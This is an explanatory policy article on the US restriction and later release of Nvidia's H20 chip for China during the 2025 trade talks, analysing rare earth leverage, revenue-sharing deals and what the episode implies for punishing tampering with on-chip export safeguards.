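# US easing of AI chip export controls during the 2025 trade talks with China, and what it suggests about punishing chip tampering

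## How US chip controls work and what China could do in return

Export controls are government limits on what companies may sell abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most capable AI chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. In April 2025, during a trade war with China, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to Chinese customers. It reversed the decision in July, during trade talks with China, and in August it asked for a share of the revenue from H20 sales there. According to press reports, officials also held back new export rules and blacklist entries to avoid upsetting the talks, and continued to do so into 2026.

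The US government may have held back because it feared what China would do in return, though other explanations are possible. Which explanation is right matters beyond trade policy, because some proposals for controlling AI chips only work if the US government is willing to punish a buyer who breaks the terms of sale.

### The legal tools

The US controls chips based on what they can do. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods that gives each type of item a classification number and a technical description. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which works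 out to about 16,000 per chip. BIS also uses other measures, including how fast a chip reads from its memory.

Export thresholds give manufacturers a reason to build chips that fall just below them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how Nvidia did this. When BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia cut the speed at which the chips exchange data from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. BIS extended the controls to those chips a year later. Nvidia then announced the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer cores but fast memory, suited to running trained AI models.

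A controlled chip can still be exported if the seller gets a license, and whether officials grant one depends on their policy for reviewing applications. Under the strictest common policy, a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS clarified in October 2023 that officials may still consider and approve applications under this policy case by case.

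An administration can loosen a control substantially without repealing it. In January 2026, BIS moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau (BIS, 2026). The law firm alert *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) puts those limits at roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The chips stayed on the control list and sellers still needed a license, but they had a better chance of getting one.

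BIS regulations also allow it to impose a license requirement on an individual exporter by sending a notice, known in the trade as an "is-informed" letter. BIS can do this without public rulemaking first, and can withdraw the letter just as fast. In May 2025, it used such letters to require makers of chip-design software to get licenses for sales to China. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for US firms. BIS also notified Nvidia directly of the April restriction on the H20.

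The Entity List is the BIS blacklist of organizations that exporters need a license to deal with. The requirement covers the items named in an organization's entry and applies whenever that organization takes part in the transaction. Under the standard set out in BIS (2008), officials adding an organization must have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that its activities run against US national security or foreign policy interests. They do not need a conviction, or even proof that the organization broke a US rule.

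### Who decides when agencies disagree

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any license application. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on license processing, a reviewing agency has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and silence counts as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the case climbs through these stages:

- The chair of an interagency Operating Committee hears the arguments and decides within 14 days. The chair is a civil servant employed by Commerce, as a former holder of the post explains in an article for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.
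- An agency that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which works at assistant-secretary level and decides by majority vote within 11 days.
- The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, where the Secretary of Commerce presides over the other cabinet secretaries. It too votes, within another 11 days.
- The head of a department that still dissents can take the matter to the President.

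The whole process must finish within 90 days, although the clock stops for various reasons and the President has no deadline, according to an older overview, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Commerce, whose secretary also promotes American business, chairs every level below the President. Some in Congress want to dilute Commerce's influence with a bill, summarized in LegiList's *Export Dispute Resolution Act*, that would make the Operating Committee decide cases about arms-embargoed countries, including China, by majority vote.

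A separate body, the End-User Review Committee, decides changes to the Entity List. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* (2024) lets the committee add an organization by majority vote but requires a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. The committee must vote within 30 days of a proposal unless every member agrees to wait, so on paper no single department can delay it. A dissatisfied agency can also appeal as far as the President, under the procedures in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. If a well-prepared entry fails to appear for months, somebody senior probably intervened or nobody put the proposal forward, since a deadlocked vote is unlikely under these rules.

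These procedures cover licenses and blacklist entries. The process for new rules is looser, and politics can change who writes them. When BIS published a rule on November 16, 2026 about renting out AI chips by remote access, it stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, according to The Vanguard USA. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained of delays at Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department in restricting certain Nvidia exports, according to Associated Press reporting cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Attributing a fear or a plan to "the US government" can hide such disagreements, because the people who wanted a measure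 and the people who stopped it may have worked in different parts of the government.

### What was under control by early 2025

The October 2022 rules covered advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them, and certain supercomputing uses in China. Three months later BIS added Macau. The October 2023 revision extended the controls to the A800 and H800 chips. From November 17, 2023, the license requirement also applied to deliveries anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this for exporters who had begun to doubt it. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on, and put 140 more Chinese and China-linked organizations on the Entity List. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing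 scheme with three tiers of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Two large gaps remained at the start of 2025. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a license. And because the controls applied to shipments, Chinese companies could rent time on much better chips in Southeast Asian data centers, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains.

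### Rare earths and China's means of retaliation

Rare earths are a group of metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in cars, electronics and weapons. Many countries have the ore, but China does most of the processing. The Chinese government requires licenses for rare earth exports, much as the United States does for chips, and it can refuse or delay them. A factory with no other supplier has to stop work when its stock of magnets runs out.

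China is also a major producer of several other minerals. The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, antimony and germanium to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's chip controls. The inclusion of antimony suggests that a country can try such a ban without a near-monopoly, because its leverage depends on how quickly the buyer can find the material elsewhere.

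Withholding AI chips slows a rival over years, while a magnet shortage can disrupt assembly lines much sooner, which gives China an advantage in a short confrontation. US leverage may also be shrinking. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites the research firm TrendForce's projection that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market will fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026. Part of the projected decline is due to Beijing, which capped purchases of Nvidia's H200 to protect domestic chipmakers.

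There is fairly good evidence that China's leverage worked in 2025. The Business Times credits Chinese export controls with helping to pressure Washington into backing down, and Washington's reversal on chip-design software was part of a documented exchange. Beijing answered the Affiliates Rule, which extended the US blacklist to subsidiaries, with sweeping rare earth controls in October, and both sides then shelved their measures. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told The Korea Times in September 2026 that Chinese officials regard any new US control as a breach of the truce and would respond strongly through rare earths. China's other instruments include an antitrust case against Nvidia and an antidumping investigation into American analog chips.

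In the most recent test, by contrast, a new American control did not set off an immediate cutoff. China's Commerce Ministry said that the remote-access rule of November 2026 violated understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened countermeasures. Yet on November 24, eight days after BIS released the rule, the ministry extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Eight days is a short interval, and the threat still stood, but this one case leaves open whether officials who expected a cutoff in earlier months judged the risk correctly.

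### The meetings

The timing of several decisions makes sense only next to the diplomatic calendar.

- **Geneva, May 2025.** The two governments agreed to a first, temporary reduction of tariffs.
- **London, June 2025.** Negotiators settled terms for resuming rare earth shipments.
- **Stockholm, July 2025.** They discussed prolonging the tariff pause.
- **South Korea, October 30, 2025.** Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the trade truce, which suspended several tariffs and export controls on both sides.
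- **Beijing, spring 2026.** Trump visited Xi, the first of their three meetings that year.
- **Washington, September 2026.** Xi made a state visit. The truce now runs to January 10, 2027.
- **Shenzhen, November 18–19, 2026.** The two met around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

CNA expected another meeting in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. When meetings are only a few months apart, a policy of avoiding provocation before each one can become permanent.

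### Safeguards on the chip, and why they need punishment

An on-chip safeguard is a function built into a chip or its firmware that reports or limits where or how the chip is used. One version would confirm a chip's approximate location, so that its maker could notice if the chip left the country named in the license. Diversion means moving chips to a user or country without a license. Tampering means interfering with the chip or its enclosure to defeat the safeguard.

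Some designs would try to prevent tampering, for instance by disabling a chip when someone opens it. Others would only reveal tampering afterwards, when the chip stops reporting or an inspector finds a broken seal. By then the buyer already has the chip and its computing power, so this kind of safeguard deters only buyers who expect to be punished for tampering.

A little algebra makes the dependence plain. Let *G* be what the buyer gains by tampering, *p* the chance that the safeguard detects it, *q* the chance that the US government then punishes the buyer, and *L* the loss that the punishment inflicts. Tampering pays whenever

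*G* > *p* × *q* × *L*.

Engineers can raise *p* with better sensors, but they cannot change *q*, and if *q* is close to zero, even perfect detection achieves very little. A buyer in China is beyond easy reach of American courts, so the likely penalties are losing a license, which BIS can revoke without notice, and being put on the Entity List. The history of the trade talks is relevant to *q* because these penalties are export control measures, the same general kind that officials reportedly held back during the talks.

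### Self-deterrence and four other explanations

Self-deterrence means holding back from an action one is able to take, and has reason to take, out of fear of the consequences for oneself. Unlike ordinary deterrence, it does not require a threat from an adversary. The term comes from the study of nuclear weapons. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the political scientist T. V. Paul applied it to nuclear-armed states that refrained from using their weapons largely because they expected this to damage their reputations.

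The distinction is harder to draw in trade, because China has openly threatened retaliation and carried it out. The useful test is whether US officials gave up a measure before Beijing had tied a specific penalty to it. The best evidence would be documents, or several independent accounts, showing that officials had the measure ready, thought it justified on security grounds, and dropped it because of how they expected China to react. Timing alone is much weaker evidence. Asked in November 2026 about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said, as quoted by CNA, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." That could reflect fear, but it could as easily reflect politeness or a negotiator's wish to keep the talks friendly.

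A government may also ease a control to end retaliation that is already hurting it. The evidence for this is the order of events: China cuts off a supply, American companies complain of shortages, the US lifts the control, and the supply returns. The chip-design software episode fits this pattern well. But past retaliation can also lead a government to deter itself. One that gave way under a real shortage in June may hold back in September because it remembers that shortage.

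Officials may also have imposed a control in order to trade it away, in which case removing it was planned and does not show fear. This explanation is more likely if officials described the measure as leverage from the start and got a concession of similar weight for it, and less likely if they defended it as a security necessity and received little. The Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials are concerned about exchanging national security decisions for trade concessions, which they say would break with past practice. The administration has at times denied doing this. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September 2026 that his side had taken export controls that are national security issues "off the table", The Korea Times reported.

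Industry may have persuaded the government. Nvidia and others argue that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and that a ban subsidizes Chinese rivals. An official who believed this would ease the controls even if China had no rare earths. Signs of industry influence would be meetings with executives shortly before a decision, official statements that repeat the companies' reasoning, and looser controls on the products that matter most to those companies, whether or not talks are near. Lobbying does not always succeed. Nvidia opposed the remote-access rule of November 2026, according to a Gizmodo report cited by The Tech Portal, but the government issued it four days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid a scandal over alleged diversion.

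The last rival explanation for the easing is revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for payment to the US government. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) examines this arrangement. If revenue drove the easing, officials should have made payment a condition from the beginning, and controls on goods that bring in no revenue should have stayed unchanged. A demand for payment that comes after the decision to allow sales looks more like an opportunity someone noticed late than the reason for the decision.

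These motives could have operated together, and different officials may have held different ones. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm review, describes heavy staff turnover, a long government shutdown and slower license processing at BIS. Some rules may also have failed to appear because too few people were left to finish them. If so, measures against Russia or Iran should have slowed as much as those against China.

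## The H20 chip: restricted in April 2025, released in July

The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, after the chip had been on sale in China for more than a year. Officials reversed the decision in July, and their explanation of the restriction at that point was hard to reconcile with what they had said in June. Both sides of the dispute based their arguments on the chip's technical properties, which this section describes first.

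### What the chip can do

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the limits that BIS set in October 2023. A comparison by Tom's Hardware lists the chip at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 296 × 8 = 2,368. The main limit is a TPP of 4,800, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*, so the H20's TPP was about half the limit.

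Nvidia also had to meet a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. BIS added this limit because a buyer could otherwise wire together many small, efficient chips, each of them legal. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* puts the thresholds at 5.92 for a ban and 3.2 for a license requirement. The H20's performance density is 2.9, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Nvidia kept the H100's large piece of silicon and cut its computing power, which lowered both its TPP and its performance density.

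None of these limits concerned memory, and there Nvidia gave the H20 more than the H100 has.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,980 trillion |
| TPP (limit: 4,800) | 2,368 | 15,840 |
| Memory | 96 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes per second | 3.35 terabytes per second |

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, matters most for inference, which means running a trained model. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers that make it up. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, this takes the H20 about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 about 21. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes the H20 less than half a millisecond. With a single user,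 both chips therefore spend almost all their time reading memory, and the H20 is about 19 percent faster even though it has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power.

Training is different because the developer feeds the model thousands of tokens at once. The chip reads each parameter and then uses it thousands of times, so arithmetic takes up most of the time and the H20 falls far behind. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, likewise describes memory bandwidth as the usual bottleneck for inference and processing power as the usual one for training.

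The claim that the H20 beats the H100 at inference goes back to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), who put the advantage at over 20 percent in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, before the H20 had entered mass production. People campaigning for a ban repeated the claim, often without saying that it holds only at low batch sizes, when the chip is working on few requests at the same time. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* does include this condition. When a chip handles many requests together, it can reuse each parameter it reads, so computing power starts to matter again. In the example above, the H20 loses its lead at roughly 44 simultaneous requests. This simplified estimate leaves out the memory that each conversation takes up, and counting it would help the H20.

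Inference had also become more important since BIS wrote the limits. IFP's *The H20 Problem* explains that developers now use inference to produce training data, to run reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs), and to let models reason at length before they answer. The H20, which BIS had left uncontrolled because it was poor at training, was therefore useful for building advanced models.

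### The restriction in April

Pressure to control the H20 predated the trade war. Biden administration officials had considered restricting the chip but decided against it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Washington with a very capable model, and H20s were among the chips it had used. That month John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House committee on China, warned the new administration about the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China*. In February Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls.

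Chinese buyers expected the ban. The news site The Information reported that they ordered about $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Most of those chips cannot have arrived before the ban, because Nvidia (2025) recorded only $4.6 billion of H20 sales for its quarter ending April 27.

The events of early April are less certain. Two people with knowledge of the plan told NPR that the controls had been in the works for months and were ready to go out that week. Then Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million, and the White House put the plan on hold. In the NPR story, Michigan Public's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia H20 chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, both people described the pause, but only one said it followed a promise by Nvidia to invest in American AI data centers.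 NPR could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner. A third person blamed earlier delays partly on a staff shortage at BIS. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond, and Nvidia declined to comment.

If there was a pause, it lasted less than a week. The dinner was on Friday, April 4. On Wednesday, April 9, the day NPR published its story, the government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China now required a license. NPR's sources may have had outdated information, or someone may have overruled the White House officials who wanted to wait.

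Nvidia made the requirement public on April 15 in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The requirement covered China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and the other countries under a US arms embargo, as well as companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of them. It applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data), or a combination of the two. The government told Nvidia that the requirement addressed the risk that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". Nvidia announced plans that same day to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States, Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters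 in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. If Nvidia hoped the investment would win it an exemption, it did not get one that spring.

Nvidia expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves. It eventually took a charge of $4.5 billion, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. On Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, managers complained that the government had allowed no grace period, although the previous administration had approved sales of the chip. Nvidia did not tell some of its customers about the April 9 notice, according to a Reuters report cited in Capital Brief's *Nvidia didn't warn customers about US chip clampdown*. The Commerce Department confirmed that the new requirement also applied to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips, and said it was acting on the President's directive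 to protect national and economic security.

The reason given to Nvidia had a basis in existing rules. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the export of chips for supercomputers in China, and BIS counts a system as a supercomputer if it delivers 200 petaflops (200 thousand trillion single-precision operations per second) within 41,600 cubic feet or less. That takes about 2,700 H20s, each of which performs 74 trillion such operations per second. IFP calculated that the $16 billion in orders would buy about 1.3 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. To stay legal, the three buyers, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, would have had to spread them over nearly 500 separate clusters. IFP estimated that a cluster at the limit would take up only about 15,000 cubic feet, so normal spacing between machines would not have put it outside the definition.

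IFP thought Tencent had probably broken the supercomputer rule already, because training its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months. The evidence is circumstantial, since Tencent's published instructions mention H20s only for fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training. After the ban, IFP added a note saying officials had found that H20 exports violated the rule. That overstated the government's position. According to Nvidia, officials had spoken only of a risk.

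IFP's paper still supports the official explanation. In it, IFP urged BIS to send Nvidia an "is-informed" letter on these grounds. The paper appeared on April 15, just before Nvidia disclosed that the government had already acted. Analysts outside the trade talks had independently made the same legal argument, so officials need not have invented it as cover for a bargaining move.

### From Geneva to London

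On April 4, five days before the H20 letter to Nvidia, China began to require licenses for exports of seven rare earths, in the middle of a rapid exchange of tariff increases. On April 9, the day of the letter, the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. The shortage of rare earths soon affected factories. Liu and Lu (2025), in *U.S., China Ease Rare Earth and Chip Export Controls*, an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, mention a warning letter from the US auto parts industry on May 9 and a week-long stoppage that month at Ford's Explorer plant in Chicago.

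The two governments met in Geneva and on May 12 announced a 90-day pause on most of the tariffs. Their joint statement did not mention export controls, but American negotiators left believing that China had agreed to allow more rare earth exports, according to the Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives.

Over the next few weeks the United States added controls. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer sets out the dates:

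- On May 12, the day of the joint statement, BIS published guidance that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in violation of US export controls, and that anyone using them risked enforcement action.
- On May 13 it warned companies against supplying advanced chips to data centers if they knew that the chips would train AI models for Chinese parties.
- On May 29 Cadence and Synopsys, two leading makers of chip-design software, disclosed the BIS letters restricting their sales to China. Siemens, the third big supplier, stopped its sales too.
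- The government also suspended licenses for jet engines and parts bound for Chinese aircraft makers, and restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for China's petrochemical industry.

The software letters covered all of China, as the H20 letter had in April. This was unusual because BIS had traditionally used such letters to add requirements for particular customers.

Negotiators met again in London on June 9 and 10 and agreed on a "framework". On June 27, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said China would speed up rare earth exports and the United States would cancel related restrictions in return. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the same day that Washington would "take down our countermeasures". BIS withdrew the software letter to Synopsys on July 2, and by July 3 all three software companies had confirmed they could sell again. The restrictions on jet engines and ethane ended at about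 the same time, but the guidance on Huawei's chips stayed in place.

Liu and Lu report that Chinese exports of rare earth magnets to the United States rose to 352.8 tons in June, more than six times the May figure. So by early July each side had made and received concessions, and nobody in the US government had publicly said that the H20 was part of the exchange.

### The reversal in July

Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10, according to *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group. On July 14 Nvidia announced that it was applying to resume H20 sales and that the government had assured it of the licenses. AMD received a similar assurance for the MI308. The promise came before the usual interagency review, which suggests that someone well above the licensing officials made the decision.

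Senior officials explained the decision the next day. Their explanations seem inconsistent with the statements from May and June collected in the Bloomberg report in Advisor Perspectives.

| When | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| May | Sriram Krishnan, White House AI adviser | There was "bipartisan and broad concern" about such chips once they were physically inside China |
| June, during the London talks | Kevin Hassett, head of the National Economic Council | "The very, very high-end Nvidia stuff is not what I'm talking about" |
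| June, to senators | Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | "there is no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" |
| July 15 | Bessent | The H20 control was "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" |
| July 15 | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" |
| July 15 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The decision was "all part of the overall trade negotiation" |

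Lutnick made his remark to Reuters, whose story appeared in The Sun (Malaysia), and did not elaborate. Bessent's two statements are the hardest to reconcile. In June, members of Congress asked him whether he planned to ease China's access to advanced chips. He cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration had "done just the opposite", and called the H20 "a very upper-end chip". When they pressed him, though, he did not rule out every possible easing. By July, Sacks was calling the H20 "a heavily deprecated chip".

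Lawmakers from both parties objected. Moolenaar, who had supported the ban, asked the Commerce Department for clarification, and Krishnamoorthi called the reversal "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's earlier position. Warren accused Trump of appeasing Huang and brought up the Mar-a-Lago dinner. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was more worried about the precedent. He wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He expected allies to ask why they should restrict their own sales to China if Washington was willing to trade away its restrictions.

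### A bargaining chip from the start?

Rhodium Group took the July statements as a claim that the administration had always intended the April ban as a bargaining chip, and noted that officials had not made that claim before. But in the published quotations, Bessent said only that negotiators had used the control in Geneva and London, and Lutnick said only that they had put it in the deal. Neither explained why the administration had imposed it. The administration could have done so for another reason and later found the ban useful in negotiations.

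Some evidence suggests the restriction was meant as leverage. The letter went out on the day of the big tariff increase and five days after China restricted rare earths. Rhodium Group also noted in July that BIS had not followed the letter, which was easy to withdraw, with the formal rule one would expect if the administration meant the restriction to last.

However, each of these facts has another explanation. NPR's sources said the controls had been in preparation for months and were due that week regardless of what happened with tariffs. BIS had also notified Nvidia directly in October 2023, when it halted H800 exports, and nobody suggests the Biden administration was planning to trade that control away. The missing rule could be due to the staff shortage at BIS. Members of Congress had been demanding the restriction on security grounds since January.

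The restriction on chip-design software is an example of a control imposed as leverage. The United States imposed it after the Geneva talks, when the rare earths it expected had not arrived. Lutnick called the measures Washington agreed to lift "countermeasures", and BIS withdrew the letters restricting the software about a week after the two sides completed the London framework. Rhodium Group calls such controls transactional and contrasts them with "foundational" ones, such as the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which the United States keeps for long-term strategic reasons. Rhodium left open which kind the H20 restriction was. The evidence from April suggests it was foundational, but officials later began to treat it as transactional.

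The June denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because negotiators have reason to deny that they will make a concession while they hope to get more for it. Hassett and Bessent could have been protecting a secret offer, although Bessent would then have given senators a misleading answer. It is also possible that the H20 was not on offer in London, as the June statements indicated, and that officials added it to the story afterwards because trading it for magnets sounded better than being persuaded by Nvidia. The terms of the London framework would probably show which explanation is right, but when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed the agreement in July, US officials had still not confirmed what it contained on export controls.

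The sequence of events is some evidence against the magnets explanation. Magnet shipments had recovered in June, before the United States withdrew the software letters and well before it released the H20. If the United States released the H20 in exchange for magnets, China fulfilled its side several weeks earlier. That can happen between governments that expect to keep dealing with each other. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, China's market regulator approved Synopsys's takeover of Ansys, another American software company, and on July 22 it suspended an antitrust investigation into DuPont's Chinese subsidiary. These decisions may also have been part of an exchange, but only their timing connects them to the H20.

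Alternatively, the administration may have released the chip because it feared what China might do next. Singh (2025), in *Tech curbs?*, summarized a Financial Times report for the Indian newspaper Business Standard. According to the report, Huang lobbied against the ban in person, and the administration reversed course because it feared Chinese retaliation and a breakdown of the talks. BIS was also told more broadly to hold back on new controls. This would be close to self-deterrence, since rare earths were flowing again by July and the danger was a future cutoff. But Singh's account is second-hand, and he does not say whether fear or lobbying mattered more. Rhodium Group also thought that both had played a part. Huang saw the President four days before the announcement, so the evidence for Nvidia's influence is at least as strong as the evidence for any threat from Beijing.

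### Would sales keep China dependent?

Officials also defended the decision on its merits. Bessent told Bloomberg Television that the United States would approve the licenses if it judged that Huawei and other Chinese companies already had an equivalent chip, and he suggested that they did. On this view, a ban would only reduce Nvidia's sales and push customers towards Chinese suppliers. He warned of "a digital Belt and Road", referring to China's program of building infrastructure abroad.

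Whether Huawei had an equivalent depends on the measure. IFP's figures imply that its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, has about five times the H20's raw processing power but reads its memory about a fifth more slowly, at roughly 3.2 terabytes per second. The 910C performs worse in practice than its specifications suggest. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed 60 percent as well as an H100. Bessent's claim was therefore defensible if he was comparing individual chips.

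His argument on quantity was much weaker. Under US regulations, BIS recognizes "foreign availability" only if a comparable product exists in sufficient quantities to make the control ineffective. In June 2025 the Commerce Department itself estimated that China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, McGuire notes, while Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s. Even if all 200,000 had been 910Cs, the H20 orders would have provided about eight times as much memory bandwidth, which is the reason to buy an H20.

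Lutnick argued for something more ambitious, getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American AI technology. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and switching to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, takes time and causes errors. As long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, they have little reason to switch. Without those chips, they would have to make CANN work, and Huawei would end up with better software to sell around the world. Huang had been making much the same argument for months, noting that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* reports that Nvidia also claimed on social media that the controls had not slowed China and had only "stifled U.S. economic and technology leadership".

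Some evidence supports this. Chinese internet companies shifted part of their demand to domestic chips after the April ban, according to Liu and Lu, but they rushed back to Nvidia when the ban ended. Two sources told Reuters that ByteDance and Tencent were preparing applications within a day of Nvidia's announcement.

But the argument holds only if Chinese buyers stop investing in alternatives, and Rhodium Group saw little prospect of that. They had learned from three years of controls that Washington could cut them off again. If the United States promised to sell better chips whenever Huawei caught up, Beijing would have another reason to support Huawei, since each advance would also bring better American chips. Huawei was reportedly also working on software to run CUDA programs on its own chips, which would let buyers move away from Nvidia gradually. Huang himself told policymakers not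 to worry about the Chinese military using Nvidia chips, because Beijing could not rely on a product that Washington might restrict at any time. A Chinese internet company planning its investments for the next ten years could reason the same way.

IFP and McGuire raised a different objection when they considered Nvidia's stronger H200 in December 2025. They argued that Huawei could not make nearly enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so it would sell everything it made anyway, and American sales would add to Huawei's sales instead of replacing them.

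On July 28 a group of 20 security experts and former officials objected to the H20's release on security grounds in a letter to Lutnick, with help from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. They called the decision "a strategic mis-step" that endangered America's economic and military edge in AI. They also warned that the H20 outperformed the banned H100 at inference, though this is true only for some kinds of inference. Nvidia called the criticism "misguided" and said it conflicted with Trump's own AI action plan, which favors American exports. The company said the H20 "will not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and would help the United States win over developers worldwide. Its claim about military use is too broad, because a chip that runs AI models well can also run military ones.

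Beijing also did much to limit H20 sales. China had adopted energy-efficiency rules in 2024 that technically excluded the chip, though it had not necessarily enforced them. By December 2025 the United States had licensed the H20 only in limited quantities, in return for a promised 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese regulators had by then raised security concerns about the chip and barred imports. McGuire thought the ban was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain something better. If so, it worked, since Trump agreed that month to allow sales of the H200. But Beijing later capped purchases of the H200 too, so protecting Chinese chipmakers was probably at least part of the aim. Lutnick's plan did not account for Beijing preventing Chinese companies from becoming addicted to American technology.

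## The revenue share: 15 percent on the H20, 25 percent on the H200

The administration assured Nvidia in July 2025 that it would get licenses to sell the H20 in China, but it granted none until August. By then it wanted Nvidia and AMD to each give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling certain AI chips to Chinese customers. Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* attributes the terms to an anonymous US official and says the deal would probably cover the H20 and AMD's MI308.

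Trump told reporters on August 11 that Huang had asked him for permission to sell the H20, and that he had replied that he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something" for the release. Trump said he asked for 20 percent and they settled on 15.

This account is odd because Nvidia had announced four weeks earlier that the government had promised the licenses. Perhaps the July promise was less firm than Nvidia suggested, and the payment helped to get the licenses issued. Or perhaps Trump reopened a settled decision when he saw a chance to get money, in which case revenue cannot explain the July decision. No official who defended that decision in July is known to have mentioned a payment.

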